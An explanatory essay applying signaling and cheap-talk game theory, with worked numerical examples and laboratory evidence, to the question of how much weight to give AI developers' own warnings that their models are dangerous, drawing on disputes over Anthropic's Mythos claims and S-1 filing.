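# When a biased party's warnings carry information: signaling and cheap-talk theory, applied to AI developers' danger claims

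## What makes a biased party's warning evidence

An AI developer that tests its own model and then announces that the model is dangerous knows more about the danger than its audience does, and it gains or loses depending on what the audience believes. Economists have studied this kind of communication since the 1970s, mostly through signaling theory, which covers actions that reveal what someone knows because they require a sacrifice, and cheap-talk theory, which covers statements that require none. Both belong to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They describe when and how far a listener should believe a warning, but they cannot settle whether AI is dangerous.

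Anthropic reported on its own product in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model so far. Elsewhere, the company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that only a small group of business customers could use the model and that outsiders could not independently verify the claims. Altman, who heads the rival developer OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing during a dispute over AI warnings that ran through 2026.

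A developer might overstate the danger for several reasons. Danger implies power, so a warning can work as publicity, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Investors may pay more for a company whose product seems that powerful, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) connects the two companies' warnings with the stock listings they were preparing. Safety rules may also burden small rivals more than the large firm that helped to shape them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that developers may want to distract from nearer harms, such as plagiarism and water use, but rejects all of these explanations. Alexander argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the risk in 2013, before the company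 existed.

A developer also has reasons to understate danger. A regulator who believes the warning may delay or forbid a release, a lawyer may quote it in court to show that the developer knew of the hazard, and customers may go elsewhere. Anthropic's S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, has raised suspicions of both overstatement and understatement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the company "downplaying the danger quite a lot". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests another possible understatement. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's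 models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Sender, receiver and bias

The standard model of such situations comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something about the state, which here means how dangerous an AI model is, and chooses a message, such as a claim, a report, or perhaps silence. A receiver hears the message and takes an action that affects them both. For instance, a regulator may restrict the AI model, or a customer may decline to buy it.

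Bias is the gap between the response the sender wants and the response that is best for the receiver in the same state. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the textbook version, in which the state t lies between 0 and 1 and the receiver chooses a number a. The receiver's payoff is −(a − t)², so the receiver wants a to equal t. The sender's payoff is −(a − t − b)², so the sender wants a to equal t + b, where b is the bias. If the danger is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1, the receiver's best response is 0.5 and the sender would like 0.6. A developer that hopes for rules against its rivals has a positive bias and one that fears lost sales has a negative bias, though either may still tell the truth.

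An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, that satisfies three conditions. First, in every state, the sender cannot do better by sending a different message, given how the receiver responds. Second, the receiver cannot do better by responding differently, given what the receiver believes. Third, those beliefs match how the sender actually behaves. The third condition matters most for warnings because it rules out a receiver who keeps taking exaggerated claims at face value.

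### The likelihood ratio

A warning is evidence of danger only if the sender is more likely to issue it when the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger isn't real. If a developer would warn about 90% of its dangerous models and 30% of its safe ones, the ratio is 3.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, is simplest in odds:

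odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

A receiver who puts the chance of danger at 20% holds odds of 1 to 4. A warning that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 3) moves the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. If the developer would issue the same warning about every model it makes, the ratio is 1 and the receiver should stay at 20%, however alarming the wording.

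Profiting from alarm weakens a developer's warnings only to the extent that it leads the developer to warn about safe models more often. A motive to understate danger makes such warnings rarer. Suppose a developer afraid of losing sales warns about only 40% of its dangerous models and 5% of its safe ones. It stays silent about most of its dangerous models, but it is 8 times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as a safe one. A warning should therefore raise the receiver's estimated probability of danger from 20% to 67%.

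### When a warning should change a decision

Whether 43% is high enough to act on depends on the stakes. Suppose a receiver thinks the chance of danger is 20% and can take a precaution that prevents the harm but brings a certain loss of 1. Without the precaution, the receiver loses 3 if the danger is real, so the expected loss is 3 times the probability of danger. The receiver should therefore act once that probability exceeds one third.

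Forecasters use the same rule for storms, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10, responding to a cry costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600, so the villagers should run up the hill if the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. At that threshold, up to nine in ten cries could be false alarms even if the boy did nothing wrong.

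At 20%, the receiver in the AI example is below the threshold and does nothing, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.60. Taking the precaution every time would cost 1. A receiver who knew the truth would take it only in the 20% of cases with real danger, for an expected loss of 0.20. Even perfect information is therefore worth only 0.40 here. To reach the threshold, a warning has to move the odds from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 2, so its likelihood ratio must be above 2. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition. With r for the cost of precaution divided by the loss, and s for the prior probability, the ratio must exceed

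[r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s]

which here is ½ × 4 = 2.

Bias can push a useful warning below that line. Suppose the developer's test comes out positive for 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. If the developer reports the results faithfully, its warnings have a ratio of 3, the highest this test allows. If it also issues a warning after half of its negative tests, it warns about 95% of dangerous models and 65% of safe ones, and the ratio drops to about 1.5. Once the developer warns after more than about 23% of negative tests, the receiver does best to ignore its warnings.

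| How the sender behaves | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Receiver's lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% | 0.60 |
| Reports the test, but also warns after half of negative results | 95% | 65% | 1.5 | 27% | 0.60 |
| Reports the test faithfully | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% | 0.48 |
| Warns seldom | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% | 0.56 |
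| Knows the truth and reports it | 100% | 0% | no upper limit | 100% | 0.20 |

A warning from either of the two senders with a ratio of 3 should change the receiver's belief by the same amount. The sender that seldom warns is less useful overall, because it gives no warning about most of the dangerous models.

How strong a warning must be depends on the receiver's prior and potential loss. A receiver who starts at 1% instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged, needs a ratio of about 50. If the unguarded loss is 30 instead of 3, the threshold falls to one in thirty, and a receiver at 20% should take the precaution without any warning. Only a credible reassurance would justify skipping it, meaning a message more than seven times as probable if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Two people can therefore agree about how honest a developer is and still disagree about what to do, because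 they started from different priors or fear different losses.

Minimizing average loss may also be the wrong goal. Stephenson finds that a receiver who wants to limit the worst outcomes over a run of decisions should accept more false alarms. In an example with a rare hazard, the best false-alarm rate was 8% for minimizing average loss and 23% for guarding against unusually large losses.

### Sincere, informative and decisive

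Whether a developer means its warnings is a separate question from whether they are informative, though arguments about AI warnings often focus on the first. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false, whatever the audience makes of it. Under this definition, lies can still convey information when the audience fully expects them. Suppose a developer always exaggerates by one grade, calling mild dangers moderate, moderate ones severe and severe ones catastrophic. Every report is a lie, but a receiver who knows the habit can subtract a grade and learn the developer's actual assessment.

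The reverse case is probably more relevant to AI. If a developer sincerely believes all powerful models are dangerous and says so at every release, its warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1 for telling a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one. This limits Alexander's point about 2013. Having voiced the same fear before there was any money in it is good evidence of sincerity, but much weaker evidence that a warning about a particular model reflects the results of that model's tests.

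A warning can be informative without changing the receiver's decision. A warning from the developer that warns after half of its negative tests should still raise the receiver's belief from 20% to 27%, although the best decision remains to do nothing. But two such warnings about the same model, from senders whose errors are independent, have a combined ratio of about 2.1, which is just enough to justify the precaution.

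### What disciplines the sender

The analysis so far treats the sender's habits as fixed, but in practice a sender adapts to how the receiver responds. Suppose issuing a warning has no direct downside, no one can check it, and the developer gains from precaution whether or not the model is dangerous. If the receiver acts on warnings, the developer does best to warn after every test. The ratio then falls to 1 and the receiver stops listening, an outcome known as a babbling equilibrium. *Giving and Receiving Advice* (Sobel, 2013) describes the same problem in hiring, where employers who believe whatever applicants say about themselves encourage them to exaggerate. A warning stays informative only if something makes it less attractive to a sender whose model is safe, and the main theoretical models differ in what does this.

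Partly shared interests can make a biased party's warning informative, even when a false warning carries no penalty. A developer may want more precaution than the receiver of its warning does, but still want less for a safe model than for a dangerous one, perhaps because needless restrictions would hurt its sales. It then has a reason to help the receiver distinguish between the two. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, such a sender reveals at most the range in which the true state lies, which here is how dangerous the model is.

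Where interests diverge too far for talk alone to be credible, a costly signal may still be informative. A costly signal is an action worth taking only if the sender's claim is true. Keeping a finished model off the market may qualify, if only a developer that really fears what the model could do would accept the lost revenue. Penalties for false statements follow the same logic. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models a sender whose cost of lying rises as its message moves further from the truth.

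A third group of models covers verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. When a developer publishes a security flaw that its AI model found, other engineers can confirm the flaw, though they may still wonder what the developer left out. Kartik treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of one scale. Lying has no drawback for the sender at one end and a prohibitive one at the other, and most real statements fall in between.

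Finally, a developer can choose a test before it knows the result and agree that the receiver will hear the result whatever it is. Economists call the study of such choices Bayesian persuasion. The developer no longer controls what is reported, but it still chooses the test and may pick one that tends to produce the result it wants. Actual arrangements often stop short of full commitment. For example, Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, while METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

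## Cheap talk when the sender's bias is known

Suppose an AI developer wants somewhat more caution than a regulator would choose for the same model. The regulator knows this, and the developer can claim anything without penalty. The regulator can still learn something from the developer's claims, but never exactly how dangerous the model is.

Crawford and Sobel worked out how much the regulator can learn, and the simplest version of their model can be solved with school algebra. As before, the receiver wants its response to equal the state t, the sender wants it to equal t + b, and each loses the square of the gap between the response and the value it wants. The state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), and both sides know the bias b.

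### Why full revelation fails

If the receiver believed exact reports, a developer with a bias of 0.1 and a model at 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the response it wants. A receiver who knows the bias would subtract 0.1 from every report. The developer would then report 0.7, the receiver would subtract 0.2, and this would continue without end, because the developer always wants to exaggerate by 0.1 more than the receiver subtracts. The receiver can therefore correct for exaggeration only if its size stays fixed, for instance because lying itself carries a penalty.

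A biased developer is tempted to exaggerate slightly, but often not by much. A developer with a bias of 0.1 and a model whose danger level is 0.1 would like a response of 0.2. A response of 0.65 would overshoot that by far more than the response to an honest message would undershoot it. So if the only available messages lead to widely separated responses, the developer may prefer the honest one.

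Wolitzky (2024) proves in *Lecture 4* that every equilibrium works this way. If the sender prefers each of two responses in some states, there is a state in between where it is indifferent. Its ideal response in that state is b above the state and exactly halfway between the two responses. The sender prefers the weaker response in every state below that one, so the receiver, who responds to the average of those lower states, also responds below it. The halfway point is therefore at least b above the weaker response, and the two responses are at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of such responses fit between 0 and 1, and the states that lead to each one form an unbroken interval. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some incorrect statements in the 1982 proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

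### Where the boundaries fall

An equilibrium therefore cuts the scale into intervals, with one message for each. Let x, y and z be three neighboring boundaries, from lowest to highest. A receiver who learns that the state lies between x and y does best to respond at the midpoint, (x + y)/2. For the interval above, the best response is (y + z)/2. A sender whose state is exactly y must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its ideal response, y + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

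y + b = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. A sender at the boundary between two intervals is biased toward the stronger response, and only a long upper interval makes that response too strong for the sender to prefer.

If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

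2N(N − 1)b < 1

An equilibrium with two messages requires a bias below 1/4, one with three requires a bias below 1/12, and one with four requires a bias below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the receiver ignores the sender. Babbling is also an equilibrium at smaller biases, but Crawford and Sobel favored the equilibrium with the most intervals, in which both sides expect to do best.

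To find the receiver's expected loss, note that the average squared distance from the midpoint of an interval of length L is L²/12, and that the state falls in that interval with probability L. Adding up L³/12 over all the intervals gives

expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

Here 1/(12N²) is what the receiver would lose with N equal intervals. The rest is the extra loss from bias making the intervals unequal.

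With a bias of 0.1, at most two intervals are possible. The upper interval is 0.4 longer than the lower one, so the cut is at 0.3. The receiver responds at 0.15 to the low message and at 0.65 to the high one. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, and so is indifferent between the two messages. The receiver's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 for a receiver who hears nothing and always responds at 0.5, so cheap talk from a party with a known bias removes more than 60% of the loss.

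With a bias of 0.04, four intervals fit. Their lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, so the cuts are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The expected loss falls to 0.013. The bottom interval barely reduces the loss, which is nearly the same in the best equilibrium with three messages.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Lowest message covers | Highest message covers | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
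| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.51 to 1 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.003 |

The sender suffers from its own lack of credibility. Wolitzky shows that its expected loss always equals the receiver's plus b². With a bias of 0.1, the sender's expected loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if the sender could commit to reporting the exact state. The bias makes precautions match the actual danger less closely without raising their average level. The receiver's responses average 0.5 over all possible states, whatever the bias, because a receiver who understands the sender's habits doesn't overestimate the danger on average.

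### Vague alarms and precise reassurances

A sender biased toward alarm is most precise when it reassures and vaguest when it raises the most alarm. A sender who wants a stronger response has little to gain by understating the danger, so the receiver can take a low report almost literally. With a bias of 0.04, the most reassuring message narrows the state to the bottom hundredth of the scale, while the most alarming one leaves nearly half the scale open. Even with a bias of 0.01, the most alarming message covers about a quarter of all states.

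The lopsidedness also appears in likelihood ratios. A model counts as dangerous here if its state is above 0.5. With a bias of 0.1, the developer sends the high message about every dangerous model and about the 40% of safe models that lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so that message has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. With a bias of 0.2, the cutoff between messages falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the ratio falls to 1.25. In both cases, the low message comes only from safe models, so a receiver who hears it can rule out danger.

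The result reverses for a developer that wants less caution than the regulator, perhaps because it fears lost sales. With a bias of −0.1, the cut is at 0.7, so the developer reassures when the state is between 0 and 0.7 and warns only when it is in the top 30%. To interpret a developer's warning, the regulator therefore needs to know both the direction and the size of the developer's bias.

Messages here are vague in what they let the receiver infer, even if their wording is exact. Blume, Lai and Lim (2020), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, point out that every sender in the top interval might announce that the state is 1. Almost all of them would be lying, but a receiver who knew the equilibrium would correctly interpret the announcement as "somewhere in the top interval". Similarly, a developer might publish a report with precise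 figures about a model's dangers. If it would have published an equally alarming report about any model above 0.3, the receiver should conclude only that the model is above 0.3.

All of this depends on the developer wanting only *somewhat* more caution than the receiver. An alarmist is a sender that gains from more alarm however dangerous the model is, and if danger is measured on a single scale, its warnings carry no information. To dismiss a company's warnings on these grounds, a critic therefore has to show that the company would profit from more fear even when its model is safe, not just that it profits from fear.

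### When the sender is unsure of the state

Crawford and Sobel's sender knows the state exactly, but an AI developer may be unsure how dangerous its own model is. If the receiver knows how good the developer's information is, the same algebra applies with the developer's best estimate in place of the true state. With quadratic losses, that estimate is the only part of the developer's information that affects either side's choice. The receiver also incurs a loss from what the developer doesn't know.

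Poor information can prevent a biased sender from communicating anything useful. Suppose a developer's tests are so weak that its estimates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. That range is a fifth as wide as the full scale, so the largest bias compatible with two messages also shrinks to a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.05. A developer with a bias of 0.1 could send a useful message if it knew the state, but with these tests it can say nothing credible, because its estimates differ too little compared with its wish to exaggerate.

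Coarse information can make the sender more honest. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of this literature, lists the expert's incomplete information among the changes to the basic model that can improve disclosure. Suppose a test sorts models into four equal grades and the developer learns only the grade, so its estimate is 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875. If the developer has a bias of 0.1 and its model is in the lowest grade, it wants a response of 0.225. An honest report produces 0.125, which is 0.1 too low, while claiming the next grade up produces 0.375, which is 0.15 too high. The developer therefore reports honestly, and the same holds for every grade. The receiver's expected loss is 0.005, about a sixth of what it would be if the developer knew the exact state.

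The developer does best by being honest here because it can't exaggerate by just a little. If the bias is large compared with the steps between grades, the developer again has reason to exaggerate. In Wolitzky's example, the states are 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and the bias is 3/16. When the state is 0, the sender's ideal is 3/16, so it would rather claim ¼, which misses by 1/16, than tell the truth, which misses by 3/16. The receiver must also be sure that the developer knows nothing more precise than the grade, which is hard to believe of a company that can keep testing its model.

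The receiver may also not know whether the sender is informed. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) analyzes this case with two messages, high and low. With probability p, the sender is informed and has the usual bias b. Otherwise it knows nothing about the state and always wants the strongest possible response, so it sends the high message.

With a bias of 0.1 and an 80% chance that the sender is informed, their formula puts the cut at 0.27 instead of 0.30. The receiver responds to the high message at 0.60 instead of 0.65 because it might be a bluff. This weaker response suits informed senders near the old cut, so more of them send the high message. The receiver's expected loss rises from 0.031 to 0.047. If the ignorant sender admitted its ignorance, the loss would be 0.041, so about a third of the increase comes from bluffing and the rest from ignorance. Reassurance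 remains credible because only an informed sender offers it.

An ignorant sender that always wants a weaker response can have the opposite effect. It always sends the low message, so the receiver finds that message less reassuring and responds to it more strongly. An informed sender biased toward alarm is then more willing to send it. With a bias of 0.2 and a 10% chance of such an ignorant sender, the response to the low message rises from 0.05 to 0.24 and the cut between the messages moves from 0.10 to 0.23. The two messages divide the scale more evenly, and the receiver's loss falls from 0.061 to 0.054. But with a bias of 0.1 and a 20% chance of an ignorant sender, the loss rises from 0.031 to 0.046.

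### Laboratory tests

In an experiment, researchers can set the sender's bias and see the true state, which they can't do with real companies. For *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in a journal in 2006), Cai and Wang recruited mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender. The sender then told the receiver a number, truthfully or not, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned the most by matching the true number, and senders earned the most if the action exceeded it by a fixed bias that both players knew. No two people were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

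Cai and Wang measured information with correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a bias of 0.5, theory allows complete honesty, because the states are too far apart for the sender to exaggerate slightly. With a bias of 4, theory allows only babbling, meaning messages that carry no information.

| Bias | States that theory lets the receiver tell apart | State and message: predicted | State and message: actual | State and action: predicted | State and action: actual |
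|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all five | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3} from {5, 7, 9} | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | {1} from {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

The central prediction, that less information gets through as the bias grows, held up. Blume, Lai and Lim report the same pattern in the first such experiment, which Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji published in 1995. The pattern also seems to hold for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which such agents played Crawford and Sobel's game, and the agents' messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew.

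The exact equilibria were much less accurate as predictions. At every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more than theory allows, a result known as overcommunication. With a bias of 4, they sent the message 9 in 332 of 580 rounds, and the average state behind it was 6.0, compared with about 5 for an uninformative message. Cai and Wang's counts imply that senders were 2.2 times as likely to send 9 when the state was 7 or 9 as when it was 1 or 3. They sent the message 1 only 31 times, but the average state behind it was 2.9, and they were 3.6 times as likely to send it in the two lowest states as in the two highest. So even where theory predicts that messages will be worthless, the frequent alarms carried a little information and the rare reassurances carried more.

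Overcommunication didn't help the receivers, because they trusted the messages too much. After hearing 9, they chose 6.6 on average, above the average state of 6.0. Cai and Wang calculated what different kinds of receiver would have earned in a session of 31 rounds with a bias of 4. One who responded optimally to the senders' actual habits would have averaged 76.6 points, one who ignored every message 71.6, and one who believed every message 58.2. The real receivers averaged 65.7, so they would have done better by ignoring the messages. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a similar result from an experimental asset market run by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz. When sellers could make unverifiable claims about quality, more trades occurred, mainly because gullible buyers paid too much.

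Making the senders less certain changed little. In one session, senders saw the true number with 90% probability and a random draw otherwise. With a bias of 4, the correlation between what they saw and what they said was 0.35, close to the 0.39 of the main experiment. Cai and Wang concluded that receivers weren't simply deferring to experts. But these senders were still well informed, so the session is weak evidence about a developer that is mostly guessing.

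Overcommunication is well established. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found it among Taiwanese subjects, and Blume, Lai and Lim name only one exception, an experiment with a market for information. It may occur because people dislike lying or because they misjudge each other. In Cai and Wang's 31-round session, only 2 of 32 people mostly told the truth as senders. Another 8 mostly added the bias to the true number, as if receivers would believe them, and 10 mostly sent 9 whatever the true number was.

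*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Subjects played in teams of two and advised their teammates on how to play, and this advice revealed what they expected of their opponents. They also did a reporting task with no opponent, which could show a preference for honesty apart from strategy. When senders told the truth in the game about private information, it was mostly their best move given what they believed about the receiver. Honesty in the reporting task was a poor predictor of honesty in the games.

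If overcommunication comes mainly from misjudging the other side, it may shrink with experience. Cai and Wang saw no learning over 31 rounds, but they note that in a 60-round experiment by Blume and colleagues, where players could see how others had behaved, senders revealed less over time and receivers became less gullible. Some overcommunication remained at the end. AI companies and regulators deal with each other repeatedly and can study each other's records, so they probably behave more as the theory predicts than students who meet once do. A regulator should be wary of counting on the extra candor found in these experiments.

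## When listeners do not know which way the sender leans

In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the receiver knows the sender's bias. But people outside an AI company can only guess at its motives, as the opposite suspicions about Anthropic's S-1 filing illustrate, so they have to judge both the AI model and its developer from the same message.

### A mixture of honest and biased senders

Suppose half of developers know whether their model is dangerous and report it honestly. Another 30% are alarmists, who always warn. The remaining 20% are minimisers, who never warn because they gain from less alarm no matter how dangerous the model is. The receiver knows these shares but can't tell which kind of developer is speaking.

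If the model is dangerous, the honest developers and the alarmists warn, and together they make up 80% of developers. If it is safe, only the alarmists warn, and they make up 30%. A warning is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. This likelihood ratio raises a receiver's belief that the model is dangerous from 20% to 40%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.29 and lowers that belief from 20% to about 7%.

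| What the receiver hears | How often | Chance the model is dangerous | Chance the sender is honest | Chance it is an alarmist | Chance it is a minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40% | 40% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Silence | 60% | 7% | 67% | 0% | 33% |

A warning should make this receiver both more worried about the model and more suspicious of the developer. Three quarters of warnings come from alarmists, but the other quarter come from honest developers and are always true, which is enough to double the probability of danger. That puts it above one in three, the point at which precaution becomes worthwhile under the stakes used earlier, so the receiver should act.

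The likelihood ratio of a warning in this example is 1 plus the ratio of honest developers to alarmists, so alarmists make warnings weaker evidence of danger. Minimisers don't affect this ratio, but they make silence less reassuring. A receiver who starts at 20% needs a likelihood ratio above 2, so it should act on a warning only if honest developers outnumber alarmists. If every developer is either an alarmist or a minimiser, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a warning reveals only the sender's motive.

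Acting on warnings reduces the receiver's expected loss from 0.60 to 0.52. If the receiver also knew which kind of developer it was dealing with, the loss would fall to 0.40. Exposing motives helps here only because the developers behave the same way whether or not the receiver knows their motives.

### What an honest sender can still convey

An aligned sender wants the response that is best for the receiver, and it chooses its words with the receiver's suspicions in mind. Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied this problem for financial analysts in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*. In their model, investors don't know whether an analyst is aligned or wants to push them toward a more favorable view of the stock. Morgan and Stocken proved that any such doubt, however small, makes full revelation impossible.

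Even a small chance of bias prevents an aligned developer from always getting exactly the right response. Suppose the receiver is 99% sure that a developer is aligned but thinks there is a 1% chance that it has a bias of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 danger scale. If an aligned developer could always get the right response, a biased developer could use the same messages to get a response 0.1 too strong. A message that produces a response of 0.6 would then usually come from aligned developers when the danger is 0.6, and occasionally from biased ones when it is 0.5. The average danger behind the message would be 0.599, so 0.6 would no longer be the receiver's best response. An aligned developer would want to exaggerate slightly to make up for the discount, and responses would no longer match the danger exactly.

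Senders often convey broad categories instead of precise information. Morgan and Stocken found that rankings like the buy, hold and sell ratings brokerages use can arise as equilibria. They also found that, under certain conditions, an aligned analyst can credibly convey unfavorable information about a stock but never favorable information, because an analyst with the suspected bias would want to send the favorable message too.

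Listeners may suspect an AI developer of either exaggerating danger or minimising it. A developer suspected of exaggerating is like the analyst suspected of optimism, since both seem to want a stronger response than the facts justify. Listeners can believe such a developer when it describes a model as fairly safe. If they suspect it of minimising, they can believe it when it describes a model as dangerous, but not when it reassures them.

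A numerical version shows how much a small suspicion takes away. Let q be the chance that the developer is an alarmist who always wants the strongest response available. Otherwise it is aligned. Aligned developers report every state below some ceiling c exactly, and the receiver believes them because no alarmist would send such a message. Above the ceiling, aligned developers all send the same top message as the alarmists. The receiver's response to the top message must equal c, since an aligned developer just above the ceiling would otherwise prefer to report a state just below it. Setting the average state behind the top message equal to c gives

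1 − 2c + (1 − q)c² = 0, so c = 1/(1 + √q)

With a 25% chance of alarmism, the ceiling is two thirds. An aligned developer can report precisely that its model's danger level is 0.2 or 0.5, but it must send the same message at 0.7 as at 0.95, and the receiver responds to both at 0.67. Even a 1% chance of alarmism lowers the ceiling to 0.91. Suspicion therefore prevents precise warnings in the worst cases, where they would be most useful.

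This result depends on three conditions.

An aligned sender can report precisely across a wide range of states only if the suspected bias is large. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, points out that such a sender can be precise only about states below the lowest possible state plus the suspected bias. If the receiver suspects a bias of 0.1, exact reports are possible in at most the bottom tenth of the scale, because a developer with that bias and a harmless model would want a response of 0.1.

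The scale also needs a lowest point. Blanes i Vidal objects that company earnings have none, so the range of credible bad news shrinks to nothing. This objection is weaker for danger, because a harmless model marks the lowest point on that scale.

Finally, listeners must suspect bias in only one direction. In the mixture of 50% aligned developers, 30% alarmists and 20% minimisers, the same calculation gives a floor of 0.35 as well as a ceiling of 0.62 on the danger levels that aligned developers can report exactly. All models above the ceiling get the same warning, and all models below the floor get the same reassurance.

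### When hiding the direction of bias helps

Alarmists want a strong response whatever the facts are, and minimisers want a weak one. Many developers probably want a response only somewhat stronger or weaker than the one that is best for the receiver. A receiver who doesn't know which way such a developer leans can sometimes learn more from it than from a developer whose bias is public.

Suppose the bias is +b or −b with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. It has two messages, high and low. By symmetry, the responses to them lie equally far from 0.5, so a developer is indifferent between the two when its ideal response is exactly 0.5. The developer that leans toward alarm therefore switches to the high message at a state of 1/2 − b, and the one that leans the other way switches at 1/2 + b. Averaging the states behind each message gives the receiver's responses:

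response to the low message = 1/4 + b²
response to the high message = 3/4 − b²

With a bias of b = 0.3, a developer that leans toward alarm sends the high message when the true level of danger is above 0.2, while one that leans the other way sends it only above 0.8. The receiver responds to the low message with 0.34 and to the high message with 0.66, for an expected loss of 0.058. If the receiver knew the direction of the bias, the only equilibrium would be babbling, in which messages carry no information, and the expected loss would be 0.083.

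Hiding the direction works because it changes what the low message means. When the receiver knows that a developer leans toward alarm, a low message implies a very safe model and gets a weak response. A developer with a bias of 0.3 finds that response too weak even when its model is harmless, so it never sends the message. When the direction is hidden, the low message may also come from a developer that is playing down a fairly dangerous model, so the receiver responds more strongly, at 0.34. This is close to what an alarm-leaning developer with a harmless model wants. That developer is then willing to send the low message, which makes its high message informative. If a dangerous model is one above 0.5, developers send the high message for roughly 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Disclosing the direction would reduce the ratio to 1.

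With more messages, the receiver can do better still. Suppose the bias b is 0.1 in an unknown direction and the receiver takes every report between 0.1 and 0.9 literally. A report of 0.5 comes either from an alarm-leaning developer when the true danger is 0.4 or from one leaning the other way when it is 0.6. The two are equally likely, so 0.5 is the receiver's best response. Neither developer wants to report anything else, because each already gets the response it wants. Near the ends of the scale, reports bunch at 0.1 and 0.9, and the average true danger behind each of these reports still equals the report. The receiver's expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.009, compared with 0.031 when it knows the direction.

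| Size of the bias | Loss if the direction is known | Loss if hidden, two messages | Loss if hidden, finest messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Messages can still inform listeners when the two directions of bias aren't equally likely. With a bias of 0.3 and an 80% chance that the developer leans toward alarm, two messages give listeners an expected loss of 0.063. Developers also benefit when listeners don't know which way they lean. With equal odds, the same bias and two messages, a developer's expected loss is 0.090, about half the 0.173 it would be if its direction were public.

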